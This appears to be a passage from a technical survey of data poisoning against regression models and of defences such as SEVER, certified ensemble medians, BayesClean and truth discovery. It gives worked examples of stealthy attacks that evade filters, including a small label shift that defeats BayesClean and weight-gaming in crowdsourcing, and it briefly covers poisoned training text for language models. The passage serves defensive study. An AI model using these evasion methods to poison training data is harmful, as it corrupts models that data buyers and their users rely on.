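Even a very small share of poisoned samples causes some error that no algorithm can remove. Suppose that 98 per cent of the labels for one type of house are 0 and the other 2 per cent have some higher value D. The honest average is 0 if the high labels are poisoned, but 0.02D if they are genuine sales of a few exceptional houses. If all that is known is that up to 2 per cent of the samples may be poisoned, the two cases cannot be told apart, so any estimate of the average must be off by at least 0.01D in one of them.

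The maximum size of D depends on the assumptions made about honest data. If the only assumption is that honest labels have a standard deviation of at most σ, a genuine group making up 2 per cent of the data can lie about 7.1σ from the rest. The averages with and without this group then differ by 0.14σ, so the unavoidable error is at least 0.07σ. In general, the gap between the averages is about σ√ε when ε is small, so an attacker has to send four times as many samples to double it.

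Stronger assumptions reduce this error. If honest labels follow a normal distribution, almost none lie seven standard deviations from the average, so the learner can safely discard any that do. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) notes that the known methods of estimating averages with an error below the order of √ε either rely on such strong assumptions or need a lot of computation.

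### When honest samples are the minority

The two-line argument shows that an algorithm cannot always return the right line, but it could return both. Charikar and colleagues study this approach, called list-decodable learning. The buyer assumes that at least a fraction α of the samples are honest and asks for a short list of candidate models, at least one of which is accurate. The list generally needs about 1/α candidates, so two may be enough when α = 0.5.

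For a model with one feature, a buyer could make a longer list by fitting a line to each of many random pairs of samples, as RANSAC does. If a quarter of the samples are honest, 47 pairs give a 95 per cent chance that at least one pair contains only honest samples. For a model with 275 values to fit, the buyer would need about 10¹⁶⁶ groups of 275 samples for the same chance.

Charikar and colleagues' algorithm avoids this search. It fits a separate set of weights to each sample but requires all the sets to lie within a small ellipse. Poisoned samples can affect the honest ones only by changing the ellipse's shape. A small change does little harm, and a large one lets the algorithm identify the poisoned samples as outliers and remove them.

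The proof that the algorithm produces a short list requires each sample's loss to rise whichever way the weights move from their best values. This is true when estimating an average, but not in linear regression with several features, where one sample determines only one combination of the weights. For losses that don't meet this requirement, the algorithm narrows the possible weights to a small region but does not produce a list.

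List-decodable regression returns a short list of candidate models, at least one of which is close to the true one. *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, 2019) gave the first algorithm for this whose running time grows only as a power of the number of features. When the features are normally distributed, the list has the ideal length, of order 1/α, where α is the fraction of honest samples. However, the algorithm is too slow to run on a real dataset, because the power is proportional to 1/α⁸, which is 256 when half the samples are honest and 65,536 when a quarter are.

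A much faster method may not exist. In *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches*, Das, Jain and colleagues (2022) cite a 2021 lower bound as a sign that the problem may be infeasible when samples come individually. Their algorithm is efficient, but it needs batches of samples that each come from one source, and every sample in a genuine batch must be honest. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) looks for ways to use smaller batches.

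### Choosing from the list with trusted samples

A small trusted set can be enough to identify the right model in a list. In the two-line example, one trusted sample at x = 1 is enough, because the lines predict 1 and 0 there. As with DUTI, a trusted sample where the lines cross would not help.

Charikar and colleagues expect the number of trusted samples needed to grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A buyer with 1,000 candidates would then need about three times as many as one with ten. This is far fewer than training a model from scratch would take, because the untrusted data have already been used to narrow the choice to these candidates. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves a similar result for crowds in which most workers are adversarial, although it covers simple yes-or-no rules instead of regression.

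The chosen model can be no better than the best candidate on the list. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms produced only inaccurate lists, so the final choice was inaccurate too. For now, learning a regression model from an honest minority is mainly a theoretical possibility. A buyer who has reason to think that most of the data are poisoned would do better to buy other data.

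### SEVER

If the poisoned share is small, a buyer can use a much faster method. SEVER, the defence by Diakonikolas and colleagues, looks for samples that pull the model in the same direction. For linear regression, it works as follows:

1. Fit the model to all the samples.
2. Calculate each sample's gradient, gᵢ = (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, which is the prediction error multiplied by the features. Subtract the average gradient from each.
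3. Find the direction v in which these gradients vary most.
4. Give each sample the score (gᵢ·v)².
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, refit the model and repeat.

In the ten-sample example, with the constant treated as a feature that always equals 1, the poisoned sample scores 1.05. The next highest score is 0.15, for the honest sample at x = 1. Removing the poisoned sample leaves the line y = x.

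Residuals alone would also have found that sample. SEVER's advantage appears when there are many features. Suppose a dataset has 500 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an honest sample has a residual of 1. Its gradient has a length of about 22 (the square root of 500) but points in a random direction, so its projection onto any one direction is typically about 1. A poisoned gradient of length 10 is less than half as long, so its length does not stand out. If 10 per cent of the samples have such gradients and they all point the same way, their projections onto that direction are about ten times as large as those of honest samples and account for over 90 per cent of the variation along it.

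An attacker can avoid this only by making the poisoned gradients smaller or pointing them in different directions. Either change reduces their combined effect on the model, so the guarantee does not depend on the attacker's method.

The guarantee depends on the attacker's share of the samples. In the thirteen-sample example where TRIM failed, 31 per cent of the samples are poisoned, and SEVER does no better. The honest samples at x = 1 and x = 0.875 score 0.72 and 0.43, while each poisoned sample scores 0.32. Because SEVER removes the highest-scoring samples first, it would start by removing honest ones.

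### SEVER on drug data

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER with ridge regression on a drug discovery dataset, where the model predicts protein activity levels from 410 features. They used 3,084 samples for training and 1,000 for testing. Their attack adds nearly identical samples whose features and labels cancel the relationship in the clean data, so that ridge regression learns weights close to zero. They then adjusted these samples until other defences failed to detect them.

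| Method | MSE on test data |
|---|---|
| No poison | 1.23 |
| SEVER | 1.42 |
| Six alternatives, including no defence | 1.51 to 2.33 |

The attacker added one poisoned sample for every ten honest ones, so ε was 9.1 per cent. SEVER's error was 15 per cent above the clean value, compared with 23 per cent for the best alternative. This advantage was modest and appeared only when the attacker added more than about 5.5 per cent. On simulated data with 500 features, it appeared from about 1.5 per cent.

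Most of the alternatives, including RANSAC and removing samples with large residuals, did worse than no defence because they removed mainly honest samples. SEVER's error stayed fairly low when the attack was adjusted to do the most harm to SEVER instead.

The researchers gave SEVER some help in these tests. They set its ridge penalty using clean data, as they did for the other methods. They also decided how many samples to remove using the true poisoning level, which a buyer would have to guess. Each of the four rounds removed half as many samples as had been poisoned, for a total of about twice the number of poisoned samples.

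### What SEVER's guarantee requires

The proof applies to a slightly different version of SEVER, which draws a random cut-off for the scores in each round and stops when the scores are low enough overall. It assumes that, whatever the model's weights, the gradients of the honest samples have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. Under this assumption, SEVER finds weights at which the average honest gradient is no larger than a constant multiple of σ√ε. This limit does not grow with the number of features, whereas the error of most simpler methods does.

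For linear regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues turn this into a guarantee that the learned weights are within a distance of order √ε of the true ones. The guarantee requires the honest labels to follow a true linear relationship plus independent noise, and the features not to take extreme values too often. It also requires on the order of d⁵/ε² samples, where d is the number of features. Ignoring the constant factor, that is 7.8 million samples for five features at ε = 2 per cent, and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for 275 features. The theorem therefore does not explain why SEVER worked in the experiments with a few thousand samples.

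A buyer also cannot easily check the conditions on the honest data, because he has only the mixture of honest and poisoned data. The conditions may not hold for house prices, since a few very expensive houses can produce large gradients that all point the same way. SEVER may then remove those houses, and the model will predict badly for similar ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd object that guarantees of this kind do not apply when the assumption about the data is false.

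### A certificate from many small models

Hammoudeh and Lowd instead certify predictions one at a time, with no assumption about how the data are distributed or which kind of model the buyer uses. They say they are the first to do this for regression. Their simplest method has three steps:

1. Divide the training samples into T groups, where T is odd, using a fixed rule that looks only at the sample itself.
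2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Predict the median of the T models' predictions.

The rule assigns each sample to a group using only that sample, so adding a sample changes only one group. The proof would fail if any other step mixed the groups. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore did not rescale features by their average over the whole dataset, because one extreme sample could shift that average and alter every model.

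Suppose there are 101 models, and 70 of them predict a dose below some safe limit. The median is the 51st prediction in order of size, so it stays below the limit as long as at least 51 models predict a dose below it. An attacker has to change at least 20 of the 70 to push the median over. Each sample affects only one model, so 19 inserted samples cannot do it, whatever their values. In general, if V models predict below the limit, the certificate covers

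R = V − (T + 1)/2

samples, which here is 70 − 51 = 19. For a lower limit, the buyer counts the models above it in the same way, and for a range he takes the smaller of the two results.

A buyer usually receives data that already contain the poisoned samples, but the certificate still works because it covers removing samples as well as inserting them. If 70 of the 101 models trained on the delivered data predict a dose below the limit, removing any 19 samples leaves the median below it. So if at most 19 samples are poisoned, the same procedure would also have predicted a dose below the limit without them. The certificate does not show whether the honest samples were good enough to give the right dose.

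### How much accuracy certificates cost

The certificate is at most (T − 1)/2 samples, which it reaches when all the models agree. To certify against a poisoning rate ε, a buyer with N samples therefore needs more than 2εN groups, which leaves each model with fewer than 1/(2ε) samples on average. This limit does not depend on the size of the dataset. It is 2.5 samples for ε = 20 per cent and 25 for ε = 2 per cent, and a model with hundreds of features learns little from 25 samples.

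One of Hammoudeh and Lowd's test datasets has about 2,600 samples and 204 features, and the task is to predict life expectancy to within three years. An ordinary model trained on all the data was right for 92.7 per cent of test cases. Using 101 models, each trained on about 26 samples, Hammoudeh and Lowd could certify that 71.1 per cent of predictions would stay within three years of the truth if an attacker changed one sample. They could certify 40.5 per cent if the attacker changed 20 samples, about 0.8 per cent of the dataset, and 4.4 per cent if the attacker changed 40.

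They also tried several ways to certify against more changed samples. One lets the groups overlap, so that each sample helps to train several models. Finding the largest valid certificate then becomes a hard optimisation problem, but a commercial solver can usually find a good lower bound. Another checks whether each model would still predict below the limit after losing any one of its training samples. If all 70 models in the example pass, the attacker has to change at least two samples for each model they want to push over the limit, and the certificate rises from 19 to 39.

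This check covers only the removal of samples, which is enough for a buyer if the attacker can add samples but not delete honest ones. It requires retraining each model once for every sample in its training set, with that sample left out. For 25 models on a dataset of house prices in Ames, Iowa, this retraining raised the training time from about one minute to 89 minutes on one processor core.

A third variant trains no models and predicts the median label of the nearest half of the training samples. This is much less accurate, but an attacker has to add a large number of samples to move the median. On the Ames data, it certified 54.3 per cent of predictions against one sample and 40.1 per cent against 80.

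The next table gives the best result of any variant for an attack of roughly 1 per cent.

| Dataset | Training samples | Allowed error | Ordinary model, no attack | Poisoned samples | Predictions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, Ames | 2,600 | 15% | 90.4% | 20 (0.8%) | 57.9% |
| House prices, Austin | 12,000 | 15% | 71.3% | 120 (1.0%) | 31.6% |
| Diamond prices | 48,000 | 15% | 73.6% | 450 (0.9%) | 17.9% |
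| Temperature | 308,000 | 3 °C | 85.9% | 2,400 (0.8%) | 20.5% |
| Life expectancy | 2,600 | 3 years | 92.7% | 30 (1.2%) | 52.9% |

Splitting the data reduced accuracy even without a large attack. With 251 groups, only 63.1 per cent of the Ames predictions were certifiably correct against a single poisoned sample. The diamond and temperature models lost almost no accuracy from splitting, because the diamond data has only 26 features and the temperature data still provided about 100 samples per model with 3,001 groups.

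### Certified limits and actual damage

A prediction without a certificate may still be safe. The basic method assumes that one poisoned sample can make a model predict anything, which is rarely true. It also assumes that the attacker can aim every poisoned sample at the prediction being certified, but an attacker who wants to harm all predictions has to spread the samples across them.

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) compares certificates with actual damage for networks that recognise handwritten digits. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the best certificate of this type covered none of the predictions. Yet at 3 per cent, the strongest known indiscriminate attack lowered an undefended network's accuracy only from over 99 per cent to about 90 per cent. The true risk lies between the certified worst case and the damage from known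 attacks, since stronger attacks may exist.

Newer work tries to close this gap by looking inside the models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false labels it takes to change each model's answer. On a standard set of small photographs, ten groups with this calculation withstood up to 26.5 per cent more false labels, in the median case, than 1,000 groups without it. This could remove the main drawback of splitting, because each model gets 100 times as much data with ten groups as with 1,000. So far, the method covers only classification and attacks on labels, and its main results are for a mathematical idealisation of very wide networks.

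Other certificates avoid splitting. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, follow the training of a single model step by step to calculate a region that must contain its final weights, whatever the attacker does within a stated limit. Mohgaonkar and colleagues criticise this approach because the region can grow so large within a few steps that it guarantees nothing. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes a method that gives exact answers for standard training, so if it cannot certify a model, an attack exists. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine random subsets of the data with random noise, and can limit both how many samples the attacker changes and how far he moves their features and labels. That could suit rating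 tasks, where a contributor can move a label by only a few points.

For ordinary least squares, a buyer can also use a method from econometrics that doesn't require splitting the data. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, certify that a result would survive the removal of any *k* samples. By the same reasoning as before, this also limits how much *k* inserted samples can have changed the result. They report useful certificates for datasets with hundreds of features and tens of thousands of samples.

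Many datasets would fail such a test even if no one had poisoned them. Rubinstein and Hopkins cite influential economic studies in which removing less than 0.5 per cent of the samples changes the conclusions. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) traces this fragility to extreme labels or correlated samples, and finds that older robust regression methods reduce it considerably.

### The number the buyer has to supply

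All these guarantees hold against any attack method, but only up to some number of poisoned samples. TRIM and SEVER take that number as an input. Hammoudeh and Lowd's certificate is easier to use because it outputs the number, and the buyer then has to judge whether an attacker could have sent more. Two marketplace accounts limited to ten tasks each would be enough to exceed a certificate of 19 samples.

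The two-line argument shows that the buyer cannot find a limit on the attacker's share of the data from the samples alone. A defence can therefore work without knowledge of the attacker's method, but it still needs such a limit. The limit has to come from outside the features and labels, for example from identity checks, the price of accounts or a cap on the samples the buyer accepts from each contributor.

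## Attacks that stay close to the honest data

TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER reduce the influence of samples that fit badly or have an unusually strong effect on the model. An attacker trying to do as much damage as possible supplies many such samples, but also has to avoid detection, because a buyer who finds poison may discard the whole dataset. Suppose the buyer detects an attack that would double the model's error nine times in ten, but misses a weaker attack that would raise it by 20 per cent just as often. If detected attacks do no damage, the weaker attack raises the error by 18 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the stronger one.

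A stealthy attack gives up some damage per sample in this way to keep its samples close to the honest data.

### Smaller changes to more samples

An attacker who keeps his labels closer to the honest data needs more samples to have the same effect. In the earlier example of 900 honest samples on the line y = x, with random label errors of standard deviation 0.1, adding 100 samples at x = 1 with the label 0.85 lowers the slope by 0.058. The table gives the label he needs for the same effect with other numbers of samples.

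| Poisoned samples | Poisoning rate | False label at x = 1 | Honest samples at x = 1 with a label at least as low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2% | 0.35 | practically none |
| 47 | 5% | 0.73 | 1 in 300 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.85 | 1 in 15 |
| 225 | 20% | 0.91 | 1 in 5 |
| 386 | 30% | 0.93 | 1 in 4 |

Every false label lies far outside the honest range when the attacker adds 18 samples, but each looks ordinary when the attacker adds 225. Making each change about seven times smaller takes 12.5 times as many samples because each additional sample moves the line slightly less than the last. Adding samples is easy for the attacker with identical sensors whom Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe, but harder on a marketplace, where extra samples may require extra accounts.

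### An attacker who does not know the defence

Their 2026 study turns the choice into a single quantity for the attacker to maximise:

α × damage − (1 − α) × visibility

The attacker uses a parameter α, between 0 and 1, to weigh damage against visibility. Damage is the poisoned model's MSE on separate honest samples. Visibility depends on where the false labels lie relative to a clean model's predictions and the ordinary scatter around them. At α = 1 the attacker ignores visibility, and at α = 0.1 he mainly tries to keep it low. The idea goes back to a doctoral thesis by Carnerero Cano (2023).

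This attacker knows the training data, the features and the learning algorithm, but not which defence the buyer uses. He plans against an undefended model and relies on his samples looking ordinary enough to pass any filter the buyer has. But the visibility term measures only how well a sample fits, so a sample with very unusual features counts as inconspicuous if its label is plausible.

The experiments used four datasets, with the results averaged over ten random splits.

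| Dataset | Training samples | Features | Models attacked | Trusted samples given to DUTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan interest rates | 3,361 | 88 | linear, neural network | 101 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | linear, neural network | 48 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | linear | 8 |
| Energy use of appliances | 9,868 | 16 | linear | 296 |

The attacks replaced between 7.5 and 45 per cent of the training set with poisoned samples, in steps of 7.5 per cent. Even the smallest share was well above the 2 per cent that one determined person might supply on a large marketplace.

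### Defences that made the model worse

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues first tested TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, and later added Proda and DUTI. They report each defence's gain, the percentage by which it lowers the error of the undefended poisoned model. A negative gain means that the buyer would have had a lower error by training on all the data without the defence.

Against the stealthiest attacks (α = 0.1), most defences had a negative gain. Even at α = 1, where the attacker makes no effort to hide, some defences helped only at poisoning rates below about 15 per cent and made the model worse above that. Huber regression did poorly on every dataset except the appliances dataset, which had by far the most samples per feature. The neural networks showed much the same pattern, and without a defence, they had higher error under attack than the linear models.

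Part of this comes from how the researchers set up the filters. Some defences need a preset number of samples to discard. Because the researchers tested poisoning rates up to 45 per cent, they set this number to 40 per cent of the samples at every rate. With 7.5 per cent poison, even a perfect filter would discard 35 per cent of the honest samples. A buyer who expected a small attack would discard far fewer. The comparison also leaves out iTrim, which estimates how many samples to discard. But the 40 per cent setting cannot explain why the filters did worse at high rates, where it was close to the actual poisoning rate, or why Huber regression, which discards nothing, failed.

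The better explanation is that the poisoned samples move the model until honest samples fit it worse than they do. TRIM failed in this way in the thirteen-sample example. If all the poisoned samples lie at one position, the crossover depends only on how many there are. It comes when

p × h = 1

where h is the leverage of that position in the honest data. At x = 1, with 900 honest samples, h is 1/900 + 0.5²/93.75 ≈ 0.0038, so the crossover comes at about 265 poisoned samples, a rate of 23 per cent. Beyond that, the honest samples at x = 1 miss the fitted line by more on average than the poisoned ones, whatever the false label is. In a simulated example with one feature and noisy labels, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that TRIM began to miss poisoned samples at around 24 per cent, although they had told it the true number.

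Trimming fails sooner when the poisoned samples stay close to the honest data, because noise gives many honest samples larger residuals than the poisoned ones. For the attacker with 225 samples labelled 0.91, the fitted line predicts 0.96 at x = 1, so each poisoned sample misses it by only 0.05, half the standard deviation of the honest noise. A buyer who knows how many samples are poisoned and drops the 225 that fit worst drops only honest ones. The line is already too low at x = 1, so most of the samples dropped there lie above it, and the next fit is even lower there.

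| Model | Slope | MSE on new honest samples |
|---|---|---|
| Without poison | 1 | 0.0100 |
| Poisoned, no defence | 0.94 | 0.0105 |
| Poisoned, TRIM | 0.91 | 0.0113 |

TRIM's gain here is about −8 per cent, and it has kept every poisoned sample. The example also shows that a model can still be useful when the defence's gain is negative. The attack alone did little damage, and TRIM roughly trebled that damage.

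### How BayesClean works

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence of their own, BayesClean, for attackers who hold a large share of the data. It works as follows:

1. Fit a Bayesian linear regression to all the samples. Such a model gives each weight a range of plausible values instead of one, and estimates the noise in the labels from the data.
2. For each sample, calculate the predicted label μ and the predictive variance σ², which is the noise variance plus the uncertainty about the weights at that sample's features.
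3. Keep the sample if its label lies within 0.5σ of μ, flag it for inspection if it lies between 0.5σ and 1.5σ away, and reject it if it lies further out.
4. Train the final model on the samples that remain.

If the noise level is fixed in advance, more data always reduces the predictive variance. BayesClean estimates the noise instead, so samples inconsistent with the rest increase the residuals and therefore the variance. The bands then widen as the poisoning rate rises. The buyer uses the same two multiples of σ for every dataset and does not need a trusted set or an estimate of the poisoning rate.

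The paper's version of the rule in step 3 instead compares |y| with |μ + cσ|, which cannot be right for negative labels. If the model predicts −1 with σ = 0.5, the inner limit is |−1 + 0.25| = 0.75, and a sample labelled exactly −1 would fall outside it. The description of an interval around the prediction matches |y − μ| ≤ cσ.

In the experiments, the researchers also rejected the flagged samples, so BayesClean kept only those in the inner band. This makes the filter very strict. Even if the data were clean and the residuals were normally distributed, a band of half a standard deviation on either side would keep only 38 per cent of the samples.

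At high poisoning rates, BayesClean's harsh filtering can help. Suppose the attacker adds 400 copies of (1, 0) to the 900 noisy honest samples, a rate of 31 per cent. The fitted slope falls to 0.15, σ is about 0.36, and the inner band extends 0.18 either side of the line. The poisoned samples are 0.40 from the line, outside the band, so BayesClean drops them all, along with about 565 honest samples. The remaining 335 or so give a slope of about 0.6. That is still far from 1, but TRIM ended with a slope of −0.19 on the noise-free version of this attack.

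This result does not depend on widening the bands. If a buyer rejected only the samples beyond 1.5σ, they would remove about 110 honest samples and no poisoned ones. Using the middle band as intended would mean inspecting about 850 of the 1,300 samples by hand.

On the real datasets, BayesClean did about as well as its rivals against non-stealthy attacks at low poisoning rates. It did better than most of them once the rate passed 20 to 30 per cent, including against stealthy attacks, and its advantage sometimes grew with the rate. It also helped protect neural networks, although it chooses samples with a linear model. DUTI also did well, as expected of a defence with a trusted set, except on the house-price data, where it had only eight trusted samples.

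BayesClean assumes a linear relationship and noise of the same size everywhere. Prices of expensive houses usually vary more than prices of cheap ones, so a single noise estimate would make the band too narrow for expensive houses, and BayesClean would discard many honest sales. It also doesn't protect against a fit so distorted that the poisoned samples lie nearest the line.

### If the attacker knows about BayesClean

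Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test BayesClean against an attacker who knows how it works. They present their general attack as an alternative to designing a separate attack for each defence. This strengthens their results against the older defences, since a tailored attack could only have done more harm, but it weakens the evidence for BayesClean, which has withstood only the easier attack.

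A small change to the earlier example defeats BayesClean. Suppose the attacker raises the 225 false labels from 0.91 to 0.92. Because these labels vary less than the honest ones, σ falls to 0.093, below the honest noise of 0.1. The inner band then extends 0.047 on each side of the line. The poisoned samples lie only 0.043 from the line, so BayesClean keeps all of them, while it drops about 580 of the 900 honest samples. The poisoning rate in the remaining data rises from 20 to about 41 per cent, and the prediction error at x = 1 rises from 0.037 to about 0.067.

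Bayesian fitting does not by itself prevent manipulation either. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes a simulated attack on Bayesian linear regression. Deleting or duplicating 10 per cent of the samples shifted the estimated weights markedly towards the attacker's target, and changing 30 per cent brought them roughly to it. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) describes attacks that do not require a complete target. The attacker can steer a single weight, or a decision based on the model, sometimes by deleting a handful of samples. A contributor cannot delete other people's samples, but he can submit near-copies of honest ones that suit his aim. Neither paper tests BayesClean.

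The comparison also omits the LID defences. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cite BIG-LID but do not run it. Testing these defences would have been useful because N-LID and BIG-LID use distances between samples, which the attack's visibility term does not include. If the attack works partly by giving its samples unusual features, a LID defence might detect some of those samples.

BayesClean still needs the kind of test reported in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which presents two defences for models that summarise text and tests each against attacks designed to defeat it. The first defence searches for samples with unusual influence on the model. When the attacker spread the poisoned samples across all levels of influence, the share it caught fell from 90.4 to 73.8 per cent. The second defence, which tests the finished model, still recognised every poisoned model. Designers are not the most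 motivated opponents of their own defences, but these results at least show how much less effective a defence can become when the attacker knows about it.

### Attacks on filters in classification

Researchers studying classification reached a similar conclusion several years earlier. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to pass five common filters, including some that remove samples with a high loss or distant neighbours. With 3 per cent poisoned data, the share of e-mails that a spam classifier mislabelled rose from 3 to 24 per cent, and the error of a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable rose from 12 to 29 per cent. The filters stopped older attacks that were not designed to evade them.

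Koh and colleagues' attacker places poisoned samples close together so that none looks isolated. The samples also don't need a high loss, since a model trained on them learns to fit them. The same mechanism causes TRIM's failures in regression. Because this attacker plans around the filters, he needs more knowledge than the attacker in the 2026 regression study.

Later attacks on other kinds of model show the same weakness. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) reports that removing the 5 per cent most suspicious samples from each class gave malware detectors only limited protection, because the poisoned files were valid programs whose features resembled those of normal files. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned training text for language models. The poisoned text survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one that had another model paraphrase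 every sample. They advise buyers to audit the trained model as well as the data.

### What stealth costs the attacker

A defender can reply that a filter still helps if it forces the attacker to be subtle. The evidence supports the premise that subtle samples do less damage. In the 2026 regression study, the undefended model's error fell as the attacker put more weight on stealth. Koh and colleagues found that on one of their tasks, telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, the attacker could do hardly any damage with the filters in place. The loss-based filter also worked better when the attacker was wrong about which learner the buyer used.

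*Pick your Poison* (2023) measured the trade-off between effectiveness and detectability for backdoors in image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 4,000 poisoned images gave the attack an effectiveness of 0.93 but a detectability of 0.96, so discovery was almost certain. With 100 images, detectability fell to 0.57 and effectiveness to 0.03. But on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset of tiny images, five poisoned images reached an effectiveness of 0.69 at a detectability of only 0.56. The effectiveness an attack loses by being harder to detect evidently varies a great deal between datasets, so a buyer cannot assume the loss is large.

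Some theoretical work looks for traces that any damaging attack must leave. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proves a limit on how often its test misses an attack that meets the paper's definition of effective. For linear regression, *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) presents a test that looks for one signal shared by many samples, and notes that the test does not cover subtler kinds of poison. The low average label at x = 1 in the 900-sample example is such a trace, but it helps only a buyer who knows that the honest relationship is a straight line.

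The damage an attacker can do while staying close to the honest data depends on his share of the samples. If a cap on accounts holds him to 18 samples in the 900-sample example, and he keeps his labels at 0.85 to avoid notice, he lowers the slope by only 0.013. Random noise alone typically shifts it by about 0.01. In this case, a simple filter for extreme labels prevents most of the damage without catching any of his samples, because it deters him from using more extreme labels. With few samples per feature, the same attacker could do more damage. If he can easily raise his share to 20 or 30 per cent, the extra samples make up for the weaker effect of each one, and a filter that discards honest samples adds to the damage.

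The buyer can also use a mild filter to force the attacker to be subtle. Rejecting labels that are plainly impossible or far outside the usual range limits the effect of each poisoned sample and removes few honest ones. Discarding 40 per cent of the data constrains the attacker more, but in these experiments it often harmed the buyer's model more than the attack did.

The argument that these attacks do less damage is weakest for targeted attacks, because the attacker does not care about the average error. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, point out that targeted attacks leave no detectable trace in the overall distribution of the data, and that success rates averaged over random targets hide how easily an attacker can change some predictions. They propose that defenders use a clean model to identify the most vulnerable cases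 and protect those first. They studied classifiers, but a buyer of house-price data could apply the same idea by checking the model separately on small groups, such as houses with pools, where a few false sales can outweigh the honest ones.

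## Defences that use who sent each sample

A data buyer usually receives the marketplace's record of which account sent each sample, along with the features and labels. This record can help expose false labels that individually look like ordinary noise, as in the example of 900 honest samples and 100 false labels of 0.85 at x = 1. Suppose every account sends ten samples, so that 90 accounts are honest and ten belong to the attacker. Errors within an honest account mostly cancel, so its average residual is typically within about 0.03 of zero. The attacker's accounts average −0.11, which stands out. If the attacker spreads the same labels over 100 accounts with one sample each, averaging by account no longer helps detect them.

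Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, prove a general version of this. Their method compares every pair of sources by asking how far any candidate model's average loss could differ between the two. It trusts a source if it lies close to at least half of the others, and trains on all the trusted sources together. If k honest sources supply m samples each and a share α of the sources is malicious, the error above that of the best possible model is at most of the order

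1/√(km) + α/√m

The first term is the usual error from having limited honest data, and the second is the error added by the attack. The table applies the formula to 1,000 samples when 10 per cent of the accounts are malicious, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Samples per account | Accounts | Error from limited data | Error from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
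| 100 | 10 | 0.033 | 0.010 |

The buyer needs to know only that fewer than half of the sources are malicious, not the value of α. For yes-or-no classification, Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that a learner that pools all the samples and ignores their sources cannot reach the best possible error, however much data it has. Each account has to supply more samples, because recruiting more accounts does not solve the problem if the malicious share stays the same.

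The theorem assumes that all honest sources draw their samples from the same distribution, but real contributors' distributions differ. For example, an honest patient whose blood-pressure monitor reads five points high would look like an attacker.

### Estimating reliability and answers together

When several people label the same item, the buyer can compare them directly. Truth discovery is a family of methods that estimate the right answers and each contributor's reliability at the same time. One widely used version, CRH (conflict resolution on heterogeneous data), starts with equal weights and repeats two steps:

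1. Estimate each item's value as the weighted average of its labels.
2. Set each contributor's weight to ln(D/d), where d is the sum of that contributor's squared distances from the estimates and D is the total of these sums over all contributors.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl rate two photographs whose true scores are 50 and 30. Ann gives 48 and 32, Ben gives 52 and 28, and Carl gives 80 and 60.

| Round | Weight of Ann and of Ben | Weight of Carl | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
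|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.42 | 53.2 | 33.2 |
| 2 | 3.97 | 0.04 | 50.1 | 30.1 |
| 3 | 5.41 | 0.01 | 50.0 | 30.0 |

In the first round, Carl's ratings are 20 points from each average, so his weight falls. The averages then move away from his ratings, which lowers his weight again. After three rounds he has almost no influence, even though the program has no access to the true scores.

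### Malicious contributors who blend in

Carl can exploit the same procedure if he lies less often. Suppose the three now rate ten photographs. Ann's ratings are always 10 points too high and Ben's are always 10 points too low. Carl rates nine photographs exactly right and the tenth 10 points too high. A plain average would put the tenth photograph 3.3 points too high. CRH gives Carl by far the largest weight because he rated the other nine correctly, so its estimate for the tenth is 8.8 points too high.

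*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, by Fang and colleagues, describes an attack that systematically exploits this weakness. The attacker adds malicious accounts, picks a set of target items, and searches for the false values that move the estimates for these items furthest while staying within the range of the honest values. He abandons targets that he has little chance of moving and has the malicious accounts agree with the majority on them, which raises the accounts' weights everywhere else. When 20 per cent of the accounts were malicious, they had higher weights than the honest ones.

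In one of the datasets, 38 people rated the emotion in 700 short texts on a scale from −100 to 100. With 10 per cent malicious accounts, the average error on the target texts, measured as a squared distance, reached 93.69, so the typical shift was about 9.7 points. By the paper's formula, that took only four malicious accounts and one false rating per target text, added to ten honest ones. In a plain average of eleven ratings, the false one would have to be about 106 points from the average of the others to cause such a shift, so the weights probably helped the attacker considerably.

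These figures are for an attacker who sees every honest rating. An attacker who saw only some of the ratings did less, and random false ratings did little damage.

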